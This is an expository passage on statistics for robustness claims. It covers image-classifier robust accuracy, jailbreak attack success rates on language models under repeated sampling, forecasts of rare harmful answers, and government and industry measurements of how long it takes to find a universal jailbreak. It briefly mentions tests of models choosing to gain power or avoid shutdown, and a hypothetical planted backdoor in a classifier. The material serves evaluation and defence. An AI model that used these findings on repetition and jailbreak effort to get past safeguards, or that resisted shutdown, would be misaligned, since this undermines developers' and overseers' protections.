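One reason for testing only 512 images is computing time. With 200 steps and 20 draws, an attack must run the whole defence 4,000 times per image. Lee and Kim estimate that one experiment takes almost ten days on a single high-end graphics processor if each run of the defence uses the diffusion model 30 times. At that rate, attacking all 10,000 test images would take about half a year.

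Using an attack that needs less compute in order to test more images usually adds more error than it removes. Testing 10,000 images with the four-step surrogate would have given DiffPure about 63%, with a margin of ±0.9 points, and that figure would have been at least 16 points too high. The 20-step surrogate on 512 images has a margin of ±3.5 points but gives a figure much closer to the true one. An assessor with limited compute should strengthen the attack on a small sample until the figure stops falling, try at least one attack of a different kind, and only then add images.

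### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random weights and processes the images in a random order, so the same recipe produces a slightly different network each time. This variation matters when a claim is about the recipe, or when a manufacturer expects to retrain the network and keep using the old robust accuracy figure. It adds no error to the robust accuracy of one particular network, whose weights are fixed.

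The earlier results of Robey and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of the noise. On unchanged CIFAR-10 images, the two groups' accuracies differed by about half a percentage point for adversarial training with PGD, and by almost four points for Robey and colleagues' own method. These differences reflect changes in code and tuning as well as luck, so they overstate the variation between runs of identical code. Robust accuracy could vary more or less than accuracy on unchanged images, and measuring its variation requires training several networks and attacking each one separately.

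A developer who trains several networks and reports only the best will also tend to overstate robust accuracy. If ten networks are equally robust and their scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score will be about 0.8 points too high on average. Testing the chosen network on new images removes the part of this error that comes from the choice of test images.

### Comparing two defences

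Two networks often fail on the same difficult images, so comparing their separate confidence intervals wastes information. A paired test looks only at the images on which they disagree. Let $b$ be the number of images that only network A classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the number that only network B does. If the networks are equally robust to the attack, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, and

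$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. This is McNemar's test.

Suppose that A scores 61% and B scores 60% on the same 10,000 images. If we treat the scores as coming from separate samples, the 95% margin on the difference is ±1.35 points, so A's lead could be chance. But if A alone is right on 250 images and B alone is right on 150, a paired comparison gives $z = 5$ and a 95% interval for A's lead of 0.6 to 1.4 points.

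Whether a one-point lead is significant depends on the number of images and on how often the networks disagree. The last column uses the exact form of the test, which is more reliable for small counts.

| Images tested | One-point lead | Most disagreements for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 images | about 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 10 images | 20 |
| 512 | 5 images | none |

With 512 images, a one-point lead, or about five images, cannot be significant at the 5% level. Even if model A is right on five images that model B gets wrong, and B is right on none that A gets wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 6% of the time.

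To compare two randomized classifiers, the tester should repeat the attack on each image, calculate the difference between the classifiers' success rates on that image, and find the standard error of these differences over all the images. To compare two training recipes, the tester also needs several networks trained with each.

A significant result still applies only to the attack that produced it. Lee and Kim list two networks tested against changes of Euclidean length 0.5. Under PGD with 20 steps, one scored 86.14% and the other 85.05%. Under AutoAttack, they scored 78.79% and 78.80%. The one-point lead reflected only resistance to the weaker attack. Even on the full test set, a lead this small is not evidence of greater robustness unless it persists under stronger attacks.

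### What a report must state

Before a robust accuracy figure can enter an assurance case, the report that contains it must state:

- The exact network and software tested, and whether the figure is for that network, the average of several training runs or the best of them.
- The number of test images, how the tester chose them, whether images that the network misclassifies without an attack count as failures, and the 95% interval.
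- The perturbation set, and what the attacker knows about the classifier.
- Every attack used, with its steps, step size, random starts and loss.
- How the attack calculated its gradient, including any part of the system that it approximated, skipped or replaced.
- How the tester combined repeated runs and different attacks, which should be by the worst result for each image.
- For a classifier that answers at random, the number of draws per attack step, the number of new draws in the final measurement, and the number of attempts that the figure allows the attacker.
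- What happened when the tester doubled the steps, the starts and the draws.
- Whether an attack without gradients found errors that the main attack missed, and whether the robust accuracy fell to zero as the radius grew. Carlini and colleagues recommend both checks, since a failure in either suggests a faulty attack.
- The lowest figure that anyone has published for the same defence under the same conditions, with its date. Carlini and colleagues' rule is that if later work reduces a claimed 99% to 80%, the figure to cite is 80%.

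## What does an attack success rate mean for a language model?

There is no accepted way to measure how much a rewording changes a request, so language models have no natural perturbation set like those used for image classifiers. Testers instead start with a list of harmful requests that the model should refuse, and count an attack as a success, or jailbreak, when it gets the model to comply.

Most language models sample their answers, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply with the same request on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that many requests have a small but non-zero chance of producing a harmful answer, even when the model usually refuses them. Worst-case robustness is of little use if nearly every request can succeed eventually. An evaluation can still report an attack success rate, which depends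 on the requests, the number of attempts, and the judge, a person or program (often another language model) that decides which answers count as harmful.

### One test, four rates

In this invented test, an attacker makes ten attempts at each of five harmful requests.

| Request | Successes in ten attempts | Most attempts succeed | Chance of a success in any five attempts | At least one success in ten |
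|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | no | 0% | no |
| B | 0 | no | 0% | no |
| C | 1 | no | 50% | yes |
| D | 1 | no | 50% | yes |
| E | 6 | yes | 100% | yes |
| **Rate** | **16% of attempts** | **20% of requests** | **40%** | **60% of requests** |

A paper could report any of the four figures in the last row as "the attack success rate". The 40% is the average over all the ways of choosing five of the ten attempts.

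The difference can be much larger in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. That is about 3.4% of attempts, but all 22 models proved vulnerable.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* describes an earlier test by AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when the researchers repeated the same attack patterns five times. If one success in five attempts was enough, a success rate of 37% per attempt on every request would produce the 90%.

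Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how the choice of unit can decide which attack looks better. They re-examined a published comparison in which a new attack on the model Llama 2 13B Chat scored 89% and an established one scored 31%. The established attack got one answer per request, while the new one got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising for the judge. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison can't show which attack is more effective.

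Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much sophisticated attacks add to simple repetition. A separate study compared 17 attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat, with about 50 attempts each, and reported a success rate of 88% for the best one and below 60% for most. Its baseline was a single attempt with the unaltered request. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, 83% succeeded at least once. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap to the best attack means little, but repetition clearly accounts for much of the reported success.

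### How success grows with more attempts

As with the randomised classifiers discussed earlier, the effect of retrying depends on how success is spread across requests. Chouldechova and colleagues measured this on 100 harmful requests with 49 sampling settings. The success rate for one attempt stayed at about 20% for all but the most random settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as sampling became more random. More random sampling made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised the chance for many others from almost zero to a small value. The average hardly changed, but the small chances accumulated over repeated attempts.

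Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to forecast the attack success rate for 1,000 attempts per request from a test of 100 attempts per request. The obvious method uses each request's success rate in the test to calculate its chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. This gives a chance of zero for any request that never succeeded in the test, even though a request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and a more than 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

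Their own method assumes that the success chances of the different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $S_n$ is the share of requests that succeed at least once in $n$ attempts, the forecast for a larger number $N$ is

$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ comes from fitting the Beta distribution to the test results. Suppose that 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts. With $\alpha$ = 0.4, the share still unbroken falls from 40% to 16% after 1,000 attempts, so the forecast is 84%. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, it is 75%. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small $\alpha$ means rapid growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

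They checked the forecasts by making all 1,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, for every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The table shows four of the combinations.

| Attack and model | Judge | Measured rate, 1,000 attempts | Obvious method | Beta forecast |
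|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench Classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench Classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Augmentation, Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench Classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Augmentation, Llama-3.1-8B | LLM Classifier | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

The ranking of the attacks in the first two rows also changes with the number of attempts. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate for a single attempt on GPT-4.1-mini, but Augmentation overtook it at 15 attempts and was 17 percentage points ahead at 1,000. A developer who ranked the two threats after one attempt would defend against the wrong one.

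The forecast was too low in 9 of the 12 combinations, by up to 6 points, which is the unsafe direction for an assurance case. It could also be too high over a much longer range of attempts. A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the forecast approaches 100% for any model as attempts increase. If a filter blocks certain requests every time, the real rate will level off below that. Feng and colleagues tested the method over a tenfold increase in attempts at the sizes shown here. The fitted values apply only to the requests, attack, model and judge that produced them.

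### What the judge adds

The last two rows of the table differ only in the judge, but their measured attack success rates differ by almost 10 points, about six times the forecast's average error.

Let $a$ be the true success rate per attempt, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

$$t\,a+f\,(1-a).$$

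Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both comply with half of the attempts. The judge is correct on 80% of each model's answers, but the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%. For the first model, the judge labels 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones as harmful. For the second, it labels 76% and 16% as harmful. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. Earlier researchers found a difference of this kind in practice, as their judges frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

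False alarms matter most when real failures are rare or there are many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer has a measured rate of 1% per attempt. With 100 attempts per request, and one flagged answer enough to count as a success, the measured rate per request would be about 63% if the judge's mistakes were independent. A person who read the flagged answers would quickly see that they were harmless.

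The requests may also be harmless. In the study of 17 attacks, 31% to 52% of the 160 unaltered requests succeeded at the first attempt, depending on the model. One of the requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in the category for political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, with seven borderline and two acceptable. The original study had presented a success rate above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's models.

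### Forecasting failures that the test did not produce

One widely used test set has 520 requests. If a model refuses all of them, the attack success rate is at most 0.57% at 95% confidence, by the earlier rule for clean tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much such a result should change anyone's mind. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of giving none in 520, and a model that does so half as often has a 77% chance, so a clean result favours the safer model only by a factor of 1.3.

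How strongly a test with no successful attacks supports a model's safety depends on how rare success is supposed to be. If one model has an attack success rate of 1% and another has half that rate, 520 trials without a success favour the safer model by a factor of almost 14. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000 and the other is again half as high, even 100,000 such trials favour the safer model by less than a factor of two.

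Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, tried to extract more information from a test without failures. A refusal is a yes-or-no result, but the chance that a request would have produced the harmful answer is a number, and it may be one in a million for one request and one in a thousand for another. They call this number the elicitation probability and use its highest values to forecast what will happen with many more requests:

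1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of every request in the test.
2. Take the ten highest values and convert each to the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that reach each score.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one request in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which CLEVER, the robustness score discussed earlier, also used. The line implies that each tenfold increase in requests shrinks $-\log p$ for the worst request by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-5}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6, so the forecast exponent is 4.2 for 10,000 requests and 3.5 for 100,000. An exponent of 3.5 corresponds to a probability of about one in 3,000.

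Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with measured values. They generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they measured the probability that a model would respond with one specific harmful sentence, using two versions of Claude and the base models behind them. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a simpler curve, the log-normal, to all the probabilities in the sample.

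| Forecast quantity | Average error, extreme value method | Average error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a fixed probability (from 1,000 requests) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an average error of 1.7 means a factor of about 50. The forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures are right, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average (again averaging the powers of ten). An assessor can't tell in advance whether a forecast is one of these. The method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve, so its errors are more often on the safe side.

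A model can give dangerous information without using one specific sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance. The forecast for the worst request was off by 17 percentage points on average. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half of the time. An answer can contain the keyword and still be wrong, so even this experiment measures the danger indirectly.

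They also forecast failures without an attacker, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions like those businesses give a model. The failures were answers to multiple-choice questions, such as choosing to gain power or to avoid being switched off. The average error for the worst set of instructions was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal curve. When no instructions in the test had produced the bad choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors rose to 14 and 18 points.

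All of these forecasts assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would require generating them. They expect the trend to continue, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked a forecast beyond a thousandfold increase.

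### Measuring the effort instead

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a method that gets past the safeguards consistently enough to help with a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. If every system fails, the share of systems that fail can't show a developer any progress, so AISI reports how long its experts took to find one.

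Experts tested two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025, and took 10 minutes to break the safeguards of one and more than 7 hours to break those of the other. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, and in both the experts found a method that got answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They used a publicly known weakness to break the first system but had to develop a new method for the second.

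The times depend on more than the age of the system. Davies, who leads the testing team, gave 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the improvements to companies' work on their defences.

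In 2026, Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is close to the earlier seven hours, but the two times don't show a trend because the subjects were different. On another system, the testers used software that sent thousands of automated questions. Expert hours don't include the cost of such automation, which may fall quickly.

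AISI calls its testers experts and expects that a novice would need far longer, but it gives no time for novices. It also doesn't describe the testers' access to the two systems, which could have been better than a customer's. Each time comes from a single test. If the chance of a breakthrough were the same in every hour of work, one success after 7 hours would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average time anywhere from 2 to 280 hours. Under the same assumption, the 40-fold difference between the two systems could be as small as 1.1-fold. The assumption is crude, particularly for a known weakness that an expert only has to look up, but these wide ranges show why AISI's result would be more convincing with several independent teams.

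Developers give less precise figures. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI said it had spent "multiple weeks" finding weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and strengthening it, with the help of automated searches and outside experts. This can't be compared with AISI's hours because it measures the time spent finding and fixing weaknesses, not the effort it took someone to break the finished system.

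FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, measures an attacker's effort in money. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it reports using only publicly documented techniques to run 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area.

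| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The last two costs are less certain than they look. If a search spends $14,200 without success, the same reasoning as the rule of three shows, at 95% confidence, only that the average cost per success is above about $4,700. Even that limit applies only to this set of attacks. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor, and the standard doesn't cover an expert who develops a new method, as AISI's did.

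The two successes make the two failures more informative. Kaur shows that the evidence from a failed attack depends on how often the attack would succeed against a weak model and against a strong one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, a failure is nine times as likely with a strong model as with a weak one. If they are 90% and 85%, it is only 1.5 times as likely. A report that gave only the success rate on weak models would show 90% in both cases. FAR.AI's search clearly separates the two pairs of models. AISI's experts have broken everything they tested, so a failure by them would be striking, but nobody knows how often they would fail against a strong enough model.

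### Proposals for comparable figures

Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of common methods between AISI and its US counterpart. Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for anyone who wants to compare success rates:

- Define what counts as success, which requests are of interest, and what the attacker may do.
- Compare only rates that count success in the same way, including the number of attempts.
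- Check that complying with each request would really be harmful.
- Report the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack, and correct for them where they differ.

They found that published papers often define the success rate ambiguously and that the accompanying code often leaves out the calculation. Readers usually can't correct a comparison afterwards, because that takes a record of every attempt. With such a record, a team can report the success rate for one attempt and for several larger numbers of attempts.

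Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard that lists attacks an advanced model should withstand. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, that grades each jailbreak from zero to three on four scales. Two scales cover how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do, and the other two cover how easy it is to find and use. The Forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments. The grades describe individual jailbreaks, so they would help developers decide which one to fix first but wouldn't make two models' success rates comparable.

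## Which quantity answers a security question?

Suppose a camera's noise makes a classifier misread one stop sign in a million. If the manufacturer retrains the classifier, the noise stays the same, so engineers can measure the new failure probability under the same conditions. Now suppose vandals find a sticker that fools the classifier. If the manufacturer retrains it to recognise signs with that sticker, the vandals can look for another one. Their choice of input depends on the classifier's errors, so engineers can't use a failure rate measured with old stickers to predict how the classifier will do against new ones.

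Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe this difference in terms of who moves first. An attacker who has to choose a method before the defender builds the classifier has effectively chosen a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it, train on them and measure how often the classifier fails, so a failure probability describes this attacker. Worst-case robustness describes an attacker who moves after the defender and can search for whatever errors remain.

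### Four questions about the source of the input

Four questions help to decide which quantity a claim needs:

- Who chooses the input?
- Can they retry?
- Can they learn from each result?
- Can they choose the victim?

A person can choose an input without being an attacker. Someone may upload dark, tilted photographs for reasons unrelated to whether the classifier fails on them. The failure rate on such photographs is a valid failure probability, although sampling uniform noise would estimate it poorly. Even a person who wants to cause an error may have no way to search for one, and can then only try random changes.

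Accidental failures can also have many chances to occur. A car's camera might take 30 pictures of a sign as the car approaches, and if noise spoils one of them, the system can still identify the sign by majority vote, but an attacker who sends 30 versions of a malicious file needs only one to get through. Calculations for both accidents and attacks should therefore include the number of attempts, though a single failure often matters much more when an attacker causes it.

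Learning from each attempt can help an attacker even more than retrying. Suppose a classifier makes an error only when 20 features of an image, each with two possible settings, all have the right setting. A random combination causes an error about once in a million times. If the classifier returns only its answer, an attacker with 100 attempts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If it also returns its confidence, and every right setting lowers that confidence a little, the attacker can change one feature at a time and keep the changes that help. This takes at most 21 attempts. The failure probability is about one in a million in both cases, but a limit on attempts protects the system only if the attacker learns little from each one.

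If an input is worst-case robust, an attacker gains nothing by retrying or learning, because there is no error to find. But robust accuracy is an average over test images, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, so it is a measure for images chosen at random. The adversarially trained network in *PRBench* had a robust accuracy of 46%, so an attacker who can start from any image would need to try only about two on average to find one that can be attacked successfully.

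Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. In *PRBench*, the network with ordinary training misclassified 5.15% of unmodified images and the adversarially trained one 16.17%. Adversarial training would therefore reduce the average number of images this attack needs from about 19 to 6.

### Safety and security

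Mangal and colleagues proposed their version of probabilistic robustness specifically for settings without an attacker, where they think a very unlikely error may be acceptable. Zhao more broadly links worst-case robustness to a system's security and probabilistic robustness to its safety.

The link between probabilistic robustness and safety is better developed than the one between worst-case robustness and security, because reliability engineers already measure how often systems fail. They use failures per hour for systems that run continuously, such as flight control software, and failures per demand for systems such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. Standards set acceptable levels for these figures. Zhao describes how one might convert a classifier's failure probability into such a figure, given the system's design and conditions of use, but doesn't describe a similar route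 from worst-case robustness to a security claim.

However, the labels "safety" and "security" do not reliably show where the inputs come from. If someone alters a stop sign and a car drives through it, an attacker has caused a safety failure. Suppose a car has two cameras, each with its own classifier, and each misses one sign in 1,000 because of independent noise. Both will miss the same sign about once in a million. If an attacker alters the sign itself, both cameras see the alteration, and the second camera adds no protection if both classifiers are fooled. A safety case that multiplies the two failure rates is therefore valid only for accidents.

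Webb and colleagues warn that when there is "an explicit and effective adversary", the failure probability may be the wrong measure, and suggest that the distance to the nearest error may matter more. They also note that the errors may form a set with probability zero, which sampling would not find.

A dishonest developer could plant a rare error by training a classifier to fail whenever ten particular pixel values have each changed by a secret amount. If each value can change by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, it has 17 possible settings, and random noise produces the secret combination about once in 2 trillion draws.

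The best argument for using a probability anyway is that a worst-case test may not distinguish between networks, as with the two in *PRBench* that scored zero under attack. This is a good reason to use the failure probability to choose between networks that face only noise. If the networks face an attacker, an evaluator can also rank them by the distance to the nearest error, which doesn't require a perturbation distribution.

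Wang and colleagues extend probabilistic robustness to unsophisticated attackers and present this as a complement to worst-case robustness. This is reasonable, because testing a system against an expert with full access overstates the risk if its only attackers have no technical skill. But an expert can publish a tool that lets unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks. An assessor who relies on probabilistic robustness therefore needs evidence about which methods the attackers will use, not just their skill level.

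### Do real attackers make tiny changes?

Worst-case robustness applies to an attacker only if the perturbation set includes the changes that attacker can make. Gilmer and colleagues argue that it usually doesn't. Under the standard rules they infer from well over fifty papers on defences, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes and didn't find a convincing example.

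The real attackers in their examples have much more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer can design an image from scratch, and a malware author can rewrite any part of the code as long as the program still works. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

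They also tested a defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken while keeping the change to each pixel value within its limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they ignored this limit but changed only the background of each image, the defended network classified none of the images correctly. They then drew a line in a random direction across each digit, which left it readable and required no access to the network's internals. The median number of attempts before an error was six. A network with strong worst-case robustness inside the perturbation set therefore failed against a random attack outside it.

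This criticism concerns the choice of perturbation set and doesn't make a failure probability more suitable. The person streaming the boxing match will keep trying crops until one gets past the filter, so the average failure rate over random crops would be misleading. The relevant quantity is still a worst case, but over every version of the match that people would be willing to watch, a set nobody can write down as a formula. The jailbreaks in the previous section raise the same difficulty, since an attacker may word a harmful request in any way that still gets a useful answer.

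Results for tiny changes can still be useful evidence. If an attacker can make every small change as well as many larger ones, robust accuracy against the full set can't be higher than robust accuracy against the small changes alone. A low result for small changes is therefore bad news whichever changes the attacker prefers, while a high one offers little reassurance. This reasoning doesn't apply when the attacker can't make every small change. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign, for example, can't control the individual pixels in a camera's image.

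Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his colleagues that a defence that causes more errors on ordinary inputs should count as making the system less secure. In his view, it matters more whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. Some simple attacks calculate one change for each image that fools most undefended networks, even though it is a negligible share of all possible changes.

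He recommends weighing accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack, according to how often attackers are present. In an example that the paper takes from earlier work, one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. By the same calculation, the threshold is higher for *PRBench*, where adversarial training lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 11 percentage points and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 46%. It therefore reduces total errors only if more than about 19% of inputs come from attackers. This assumes that all errors are equally serious, that all attackers stay within the benchmark's perturbation set, and that both networks face the same share of attackers, although a classifier that is easy to fool will probably attract more.

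### Can the attack itself have a probability?

Risk analysts have faced the same problem with terrorism. A common formula multiplies the threat (the probability of an attack), the vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and the consequence of success. An assessor might be tempted to use a robustness figure for the vulnerability.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores correlations between its parts. Suppose a classifier always fails under attack at night and never by day, and attackers strike every night and only then. A random twelve-hour period has a 50% chance of an attack and a 50% chance that the classifier is vulnerable. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of a successful attack, but the true figure is 50%, because the attackers choose the periods in which the classifier is vulnerable.

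Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that publishing an estimate can make it wrong. Publishing an earthquake forecast doesn't affect whether the earthquake occurs. But if defenders publish a ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker always chooses the middle one, the attacks at the top will never happen. An attacker who trusts the ranking and picks the top attack would make the same list correct.

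Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may know things the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of past attacks by two methods.

| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

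Both groups succeed about twice as often with method B as with method A. A looks more dangerous in the first row only because elite attackers used it more. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against A, and if this pushes attackers towards B, each group will succeed about twice as often as before. A company that ranks threats to its classifier by the success rates in its own logs could make the same mistake.

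Brown and Cox argue that an analyst who works only from the defender's information will often make poor decisions. They were responding to the claim that a probability for an attacker's action is no different in principle from a probability for an equipment failure, since both depend on what the analyst currently knows. That claim is hard to refute as philosophy, because one can assign a probability to anything uncertain.

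In another of their examples, a defender can protect one of two targets heavily or both lightly. An attack on target A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on target B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the target is undefended, 200,000 if it is lightly defended and 100,000 if it is heavily defended. If the attacker has no further information, B is the obvious target, and the defender should protect it heavily. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work, they will choose A the 40% of the time that it would not. Protecting both targets then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for protecting only B.

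They recommend listing what the attacker might be able to learn and choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst of these cases. If the attacker can investigate both targets, protecting only B has an expected loss of 342,000 lives. Protecting both has an expected loss of at most 144,000 in the cases they describe. Their method resembles taking the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of distributions, as discussed earlier, but here the set comes from a list of what the attacker could learn, which a reviewer can check.

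Cox similarly recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choosing a defence based on those predictions. Adversarial training has the same structure, where the search for adversarial examples corresponds to the attacker's response. Worst-case robustness is therefore close to what these risk analysts would recommend once the attacker has decided to attack. A probability can be a reasonable answer to the separate question of whether anyone will attack, if it accounts for how attackers would react to the defence.

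### What cryptography can offer

One successful attack can show that a system is insecure, but no number of failed attacks can show that it is secure. This makes some claims impossible to refute. A developer who claims that a classifier "resists realistic attacks" can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic. Similarly, supporters of the claim that every classifier without adversarial training is insecure can attribute years without a successful attack to luck.

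Evidence can contradict more precise claims. A single allowed change that causes an error refutes a claim of worst-case robustness. Three errors in 100,000 random draws are strong evidence against a claimed failure probability of one in a million, since three or more would occur only about 0.015% of the time if the claim were true.

Cryptographers use a form of claim that also specifies the attacker's resources, stating that every attacker with resources of at most $t$ succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The resources may include computing steps and queries to the system. For example, an attacker who makes $t$ guesses at a random 128-bit key succeeds with probability $t/2^{128}$, so even $2^{80}$ guesses have only about a 4 in a quadrillion chance of success. The probability comes from the random choice of the key and any random choices by the attacker. The bound covers the best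 possible method within the resource limit, and it doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to attack.

For more complicated systems, cryptographers usually prove that anyone who could break the system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently, such as factoring a very large number. Szyller (2026), in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, contrasts this with machine learning, where the usual evidence is that the developers tried to break their own system and failed. He points out that relying on this evidence means assuming that no one will ever be better at attacking the system than its developers.

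Several parts of the cryptographic claim also apply to classifiers. An assessor can state the attacker's computing budget, access and number of queries, and define success. For a classifier that randomizes its answers, the seed can play the role of the key. The one-attempt accuracy then combines a worst case over the attacker's changes with a probability over seeds. But a change that works for one seed often works for many others, whereas a wrong guess at a key doesn't help the attacker.

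A certificate is stronger than most cryptographic claims in one respect, because it holds however much computing power the attacker has. For a given input and a given set of changes, it rules out a successful attack, though certificates based on sampling have a small chance of being false. Cohen and colleagues' certificates for randomised smoothing rest on a proof, although Szyller describes the method as empirical. He is right that the certificates don't cover changes such as rotations or shifts in colour.

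The most important part does not carry over, because no hard mathematical problem protects a trained network. Proving that no small change causes an error is intractable in general, but this hinders only the defender. An attacker needs to find just one such change and can often do so in a few dozen steps.

Cryptographers haven't proved that the problems their systems rely on are hard. Their confidence, like confidence in a network that has withstood attacks, comes from failed attempts. But researchers have concentrated those attempts on a few problems that many systems share, whereas each newly trained network is a new problem, so failed attacks on one network are weaker evidence about another. The defender also can't make a network harder to attack by a known amount, whereas each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it.

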